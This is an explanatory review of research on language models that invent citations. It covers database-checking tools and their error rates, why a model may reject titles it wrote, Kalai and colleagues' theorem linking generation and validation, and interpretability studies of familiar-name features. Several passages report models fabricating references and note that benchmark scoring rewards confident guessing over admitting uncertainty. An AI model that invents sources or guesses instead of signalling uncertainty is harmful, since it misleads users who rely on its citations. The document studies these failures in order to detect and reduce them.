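The last rule has few false alarms but seems to miss three-quarters of the faulty entries. Most of those entries have a real title and a wrong detail somewhere else, so an existence check correctly finds the title. The rule also misses titles that are slightly wrong, because the search accepted any title at least 85% similar.

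A failed search can produce the same error as a gap in coverage. During the evaluation, Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key. A system that treats such a rejection as "no record found" will flag real papers as fabricated.

Comparing a record's details with the citation makes up for the weakness of a title search. Kim and colleagues' program, bibtex-updater, searches Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar, picks the record that best matches the title and authors, and then compares the DOI, year and venue. On the ChatGPT citations, it flagged all 139 invented articles and 13 (7.6%) of the correct citations. Many of these false alarms came from strict matching of subtitles and punctuation, or from articles with different online and print dates. Sonnet 4.6 did about as well from memory, flagging 96.1% of the invented articles and 5.8% of the correct citations, but the program also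 provides a record that a person can inspect.

How much a model gains from tools depends on how well the databases cover the works. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as its only tool wrongly flagged 47.0% of the correct machine learning entries, but only 4.5% of the correct ChatGPT citations. Kim and colleagues explain that the correct ChatGPT citations are to well-indexed journal articles, which bibtex-updater could confirm, so the model rarely had to interpret a partial match.

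### Looking up first and asking the model later

A two-stage check uses the model only for entries that an initial database check leaves unresolved. Kim and colleagues first ran bibtex-updater on all 1,119 entries. It accepted 498, flagged 384 and left 237 unresolved. They then passed the 237 to a language model, which could run up to five further lookups for each, and flagged any still unresolved.

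| Second stage | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.4% | 3.9% |

On 831 held-out test entries, the version with Sonnet 4.6 again detected 99.0%, with 5.8% false alarms. But Kim and colleagues built bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and its checks partly mirror the benchmark's error types. They present the results as an upper limit and leave testing other first-stage programs for future work.

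The counts also suggest that the language model contributed very little. Sonnet 4.6 accepted two of the 237 unresolved entries, called 151 hallucinated and left 84 open. Open entries counted as flagged, so flagging all 237 without using the model would have changed only two results. GPT-5.1 accepted eleven entries, and the published rates imply that at least ten of those were faulty.

This worked because more than half the entries in the test set were faulty, including nearly all the unresolved ones. In an ordinary manuscript, most references that a database can't confirm will be real but obscure. The second stage would then have to identify the real ones, which it hardly did here. Even on the benchmark, flagging every unresolved entry gave a false alarm rate of 14.0% in a separate run of bibtex-updater on its own.

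Li and colleagues built a similar system, CiteTracer, that checks a store of earlier results, follows any links in the reference, then searches eight academic databases and finally the web. It stops early only if it finds evidence that the citation is real. If one database has no record, it moves on to the next source, which avoids the mistake that GPT-5.1 made. Simple matching rules settled 61.7% of the citations without a language model, and 34.7% went on to models that specialised in one type of verdict.

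CiteTracer labelled 99.8% of the faulty citations in the researchers' own benchmark as hallucinated, along with 3.3% of the real ones. It also caught 929 of 957 fabrications that had led two conferences to reject submissions. This second set contained no real references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. The conference chairs had also already found these fabrications, which may make them easier to detect than those the chairs missed.

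Public checking tools did much worse on ordinary documents. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools that look up references in databases. They used 104 hand-checked references from three documents. Of these, 33 were problematic, some because the work couldn't be found and others because details were wrong.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Correct references flagged |
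|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 |

Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the correct references. HalRef flagged correct and problematic references at almost the same rate, so its flags did little to distinguish the two in this test. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document.

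Li and colleagues also tested Hallucinator. When it read a bibliography file, it flagged 24.5% of their faulty citations and 3.0% of the real ones, compared with 88% and 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. Most of Li and colleagues' faulty citations had one wrong field, and Hallucinator bases its verdict on the title and authors, so a wrong year or page number would not affect the result. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of their false alarms to incomplete databases, access limits and errors in extracting references from PDFs. Copying each title by hand into a catalogue search avoids the extraction errors.

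## Why a model can reject a reference it invented

A model can invent a title and then, in a fresh session, answer "no" when asked whether the work exists. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 did this often enough for its answers to separate most of its real titles from its invented ones. The same model, with the same training, can do both because writing a title and judging one are different tasks, and judging is in some ways easier.

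### Writing a title and judging one

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) describes the two tasks as a generator query, which asks for an answer, and a validator query, which asks the same model whether that answer is correct. In the simplest version of its definition, a model is consistent if it accepts its own answer, so a model that writes a title and then answers "no" is inconsistent.

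A model can reject a reference it invented partly because a direct question about the title lets it answer "no". A prompt for five references pushes it to write five titles, even if none of the titles it could write is likely to be real.

The model also has to write the title from left to right. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting each word of a ten-word title right. It will then complete the real title about 60% of the time, and it can't go back to correct a wrong word. An early mistake can also lead to further ones. Zhang and colleagues described this effect, called snowballing, in 2023, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions it among the causes of hallucination that earlier researchers have proposed. When the model judges a title, it can read the whole title before it answers.

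Recognising a title may also take less memory than reproducing it. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) compares judging facts to membership testing, in which a program with limited memory decides whether an item belongs to a set. Bloom filters do this by storing a compressed trace of each item instead of the item. A Bloom filter that accepts every title in its set and wrongly accepts only 1% of others needs about ten bits per title, far fewer than the title's text would take. A language model isn't a Bloom filter, but it too might store enough to recognise a title without storing enough to reproduce it.

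But an inconsistent pair of answers doesn't prove that the model can identify its inventions. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) considers a model that is uncertain which answers are correct, and treats its output as a mixture of the possibilities. Suppose such a model has narrowed a topic down to ten plausible titles and exactly two are real, but it doesn't know which two. It writes each title 10% of the time, so 80% of its references are invented. If asked whether any one of the ten exists, it should estimate a 20% chance and answer "no". It therefore rejects the two real works along with the eight inventions.

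### The argument from self-detection

Agrawal and colleagues used their results to argue that the way models generate text is partly responsible for hallucination. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model can distinguish its invented titles from real ones by answering questions about them.
2. The questions supply no outside information, so the information that separates the titles must already be in the model.
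3. The same model wrote the titles, so it had this information when it wrote them.
4. At least part of the fault therefore lies in generation, and a different way of generating text could reduce the number of inventions.

They conclude cautiously that hallucination is "not entirely a problem of training" and recommend work on better decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.

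The first step holds for GPT-4 but hardly for the smallest Llama 2 model, which did little better than guessing.

The third step is the weakest. A model has the complete title only after writing it, and information that helps it judge ten words together may not help it choose the third word. Some evidence suggests that a useful signal exists earlier. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a classifier on a model's internal activity, recorded before the model began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the model would hallucinate, with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. But a classifier trained on labelled examples may pick up signals that the model doesn't use when it writes.

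Even without the third step, a weaker version of the conclusion holds. A program could have the model write twenty titles, ask it about each one in a fresh session, and keep those the model accepts. This is a different way of generating references with the same model, and it will reduce the share of invented ones if the model accepts real titles more often than invented ones. But it can't add real works, so if the model has retained only two titles on the topic, filtering won't produce five real ones.

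Developers can also train a model to check itself. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to reason about whether their own answers to factual questions were valid. The models then gave substantially fewer wrong answers and still answered most of the questions. Training fixed these errors, even though the model may be learning to make better use of information it already has. A developer therefore can't tell from evidence that a model can detect its errors whether to change the training or the decoding.

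### Stored knowledge or the sound of a title

A model might also answer "no" because of how a title sounds. It could accept titles that resemble famous ones, or that are generic enough to suit any field, and reject those that combine unusual terms. It would then reject many of its inventions without having learned anything about which works exist. The second step of the argument would still be true, but the model's information would be about what titles usually look like.

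The older results are mixed. The 2023 errors on invented surveys and book chapters fit this objection, but GPT-4's answers about court cases in 2024 didn't vary with how famous the cases were.

A better test would use two versions of a model with different training cutoffs, and papers published between the two dates. The tester would pair each real title with an altered one that reads equally well and that no search can find. As with any control titles published after the cutoff, a preference for the real titles in the older version must come from their wording. If the newer version prefers them by a much wider margin, it has probably stored something about the papers. These made-up yes rates show how the two explanations would differ:

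| | Older version, real titles | Older version, altered titles | Newer version, real titles | Newer version, altered titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 40% | 38% | 65% | 39% |
| Sound of the title | 40% | 38% | 55% | 53% |

In the second row, the newer version answers "yes" more often, but its preference for real titles hasn't grown. The newer version might also be better at noticing unnatural wording. To rule this out, the tester could add pairs based on papers published after both cutoffs. The margin on those pairs should stay the same.

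### A theorem about generating and judging

Adam Kalai, who also worked on the 2023 study of references, and his colleagues proved a mathematical relationship between the two tasks. Their theorem applies to base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and assumes that this text contains no errors.

For each prompt *c*, the plausible responses divide into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. The theorem uses three quantities:

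- **err** is the probability that the model writes an error.
- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on a yes/no test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid responses drawn from the training data, and half are errors chosen at random. The model counts as answering "valid" if the probability it gives to writing that response is above a threshold of 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
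- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all responses above the threshold and the share of the training data that these responses make up.

The theorem states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|*V*| / min|*E*| − δ

The maximum and minimum are taken over all prompts, and the threshold uses the same minimum. With a single prompt, they are the sizes of the two sets.

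Suppose that ten real titles would answer a prompt, all equally common in the training data, and that 1,000 invented titles would sound plausible. The threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, and the model gives the titles these probabilities:

| Titles | Number | Probability of each | Total | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, well learned | 8 | 8% | 64% | valid |
| Real, poorly learned | 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | error |
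| Invented, more likely | 100 | 0.2% | 20% | valid |
| Invented, less likely | 900 | about 0.018% | 15.9% | error |

The model misclassifies 20% of the real items and 10% of the invented ones, so err_iiv is 15%. The first correction is 10/1,000, or 1%. The titles above the threshold have a total probability of 84% but make up 80% of the training data, so δ is 4%. The model must therefore write an invented title at least 30 − 1 − 4 = 25% of the time, and it actually does so 35.9% of the time.

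The factor of 2 appears because err_iiv averages the misclassification rates for real and invented items, but both kinds of mistake add to the errors in the model's output. If an invented title's probability is above the threshold, the model will sometimes write that title. If a real title's probability is below the threshold, a calibrated model has to give the missing probability to other outputs, most of which are inventions.

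#### Facts that appear once

The theorem has a special case for arbitrary facts, which have one right answer that nobody could work out from other facts. A dissertation title is close to being such a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two chatbots were also wrong.

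For such facts, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The exact bound subtracts several corrections, one of which depends on the number of training examples. That correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million.

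This result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which gives references to non-existent articles as an example of hallucination. The result applies less directly to a request for papers on a topic, which has many right answers.

#### What the theorem doesn't imply

The theorem doesn't predict how a model will answer when someone asks whether a title exists. The "Is-It-Valid" test uses the probability that the model writes a response, which may be quite different from the probability that it answers "yes" when asked about that response.

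Success on the test doesn't guarantee accurate writing either. Suppose the model in the example gave half of its probability to a single invented title and divided the rest equally among the ten real ones. It would misclassify only one of the 1,000 inventions and none of the real titles, so err_iiv would be 0.05% and δ would be zero, but half of the titles it wrote would be invented.

The bound can also be too weak to be useful. If a broad topic had 600 real titles and 1,000 plausible invented ones, the first correction alone would subtract 60 percentage points from the bound.

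The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

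This kind of scoring could by itself lead a model to write a title and later reject it. Suppose a title has a 20% chance of being real. Writing it earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns nothing, so the model should write it. If the model is then asked whether the work exists, "no" earns 0.8 points on average and "yes" earns 0.2, so the same 20% estimate favours "no". Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. With a one-point penalty, writing the title would earn −0.6 points on average, so declining would be better.

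### Features that mark familiar names

Experiments on models' internal activity give more direct evidence that they register whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

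Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The feature for known names responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the one for unknown names to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". A model that judged titles only by their general style would struggle to tell these pairs apart, so the examples suggest that the model uses stored knowledge. But the real works are very famous, and a model may have retained too little about an obscure paper to notice a changed word. An obscure film also counts as unknown if the model can't recall any facts about it, so the features track familiarity, as the activity of the Polish models did.

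The team then used 100 questions about unknown names to test whether the features affect behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller model decline almost every question. Preventing the model from using that feature sharply reduced refusals. The second result is better evidence about normal use, because the signal added in the first test was about twice as strong as the model's ordinary activity. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to make up details about a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

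In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Known-name features suppress the model's default refusal, according to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post about a follow-up experiment. The mechanism can fail with references. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

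The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, and this blocked the refusal even though it couldn't recall a paper of his. A request for references on a well-known topic might work the same way. The topic is familiar, so the model answers and makes up a title. When asked about that title in a fresh session, the model doesn't recognise it, so it answers "no".

The Karpathy example supports only the first half of this explanation. The paper in the model's answer is real, so "yes" would be the right answer if the model were asked whether it exists. The mechanism is also only partly understood, because activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

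### When internal signals and answers disagree

A model may register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer "yes". Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 model "Are you sure you know the movie…?" and similar questions, and told it to answer yes or no. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, its answers about known names shifted towards "no", so the feature had some influence. But a tester who relied on the answers would have missed much of what the internal activity showed.

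Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared direct answers with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Questions | Direct answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| General yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
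| True and false statements (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Part of the gap on the true and false statements may come from practice rather than from knowledge that the model has but doesn't express, because the probes had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When the researchers also trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe by 4.0 percentage points on the true and false statements and 6.9 points on the science questions. The probe was still more accurate by 1.7 points on the general questions.

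In most disagreements, either the probe or the direct answer was uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were rare except on the true and false statements. Liu and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from different ways of arriving at a prediction, with no sign of an intention to mislead. They also found that combining the two methods improved accuracy in four of six comparisons, so each method was right about some questions that the other got wrong.

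### Recall and citation counts

Whether a model can recall a paper depends strongly on how often others cite it. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked the 100 results by hand. Of these, 17 were invented, 68 were real papers with wrong details, and 15 were entirely correct.

For the real papers, Niimi measured how similar each generated record was to the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. The fitted line predicts a similarity of about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The model reproduced records almost word for word for papers with more than roughly 1,200 citations. It recalled titles and first authors at lower citation counts than venues and page numbers, and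 it hardly learned publication years.

The model chose which papers to list and probably picked those it could recall best, so the sample provides little evidence about obscure works. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) covered rarer subjects by asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system scored 8,913 references on their title, authors, year, venue and identifier.

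Model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores among 16 models from four families. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in publications raised the average score by about 0.08, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the families. These results suggest that generation is not the main cause of invented references, because the models did worst where they had learned or could store the least. But Smith and colleagues used the size of the topic rather than each paper's citation count, so their formula can't distinguish a famous paper in a small field from an obscure one in a large field.

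Neither study asked the models whether the works existed. A tester can address this by sorting the real control titles by citation count. If models say yes to real titles with fewer than, say, 50 citations only as often as they do to invented ones, a "no" about such a paper is no evidence that it is fabricated.
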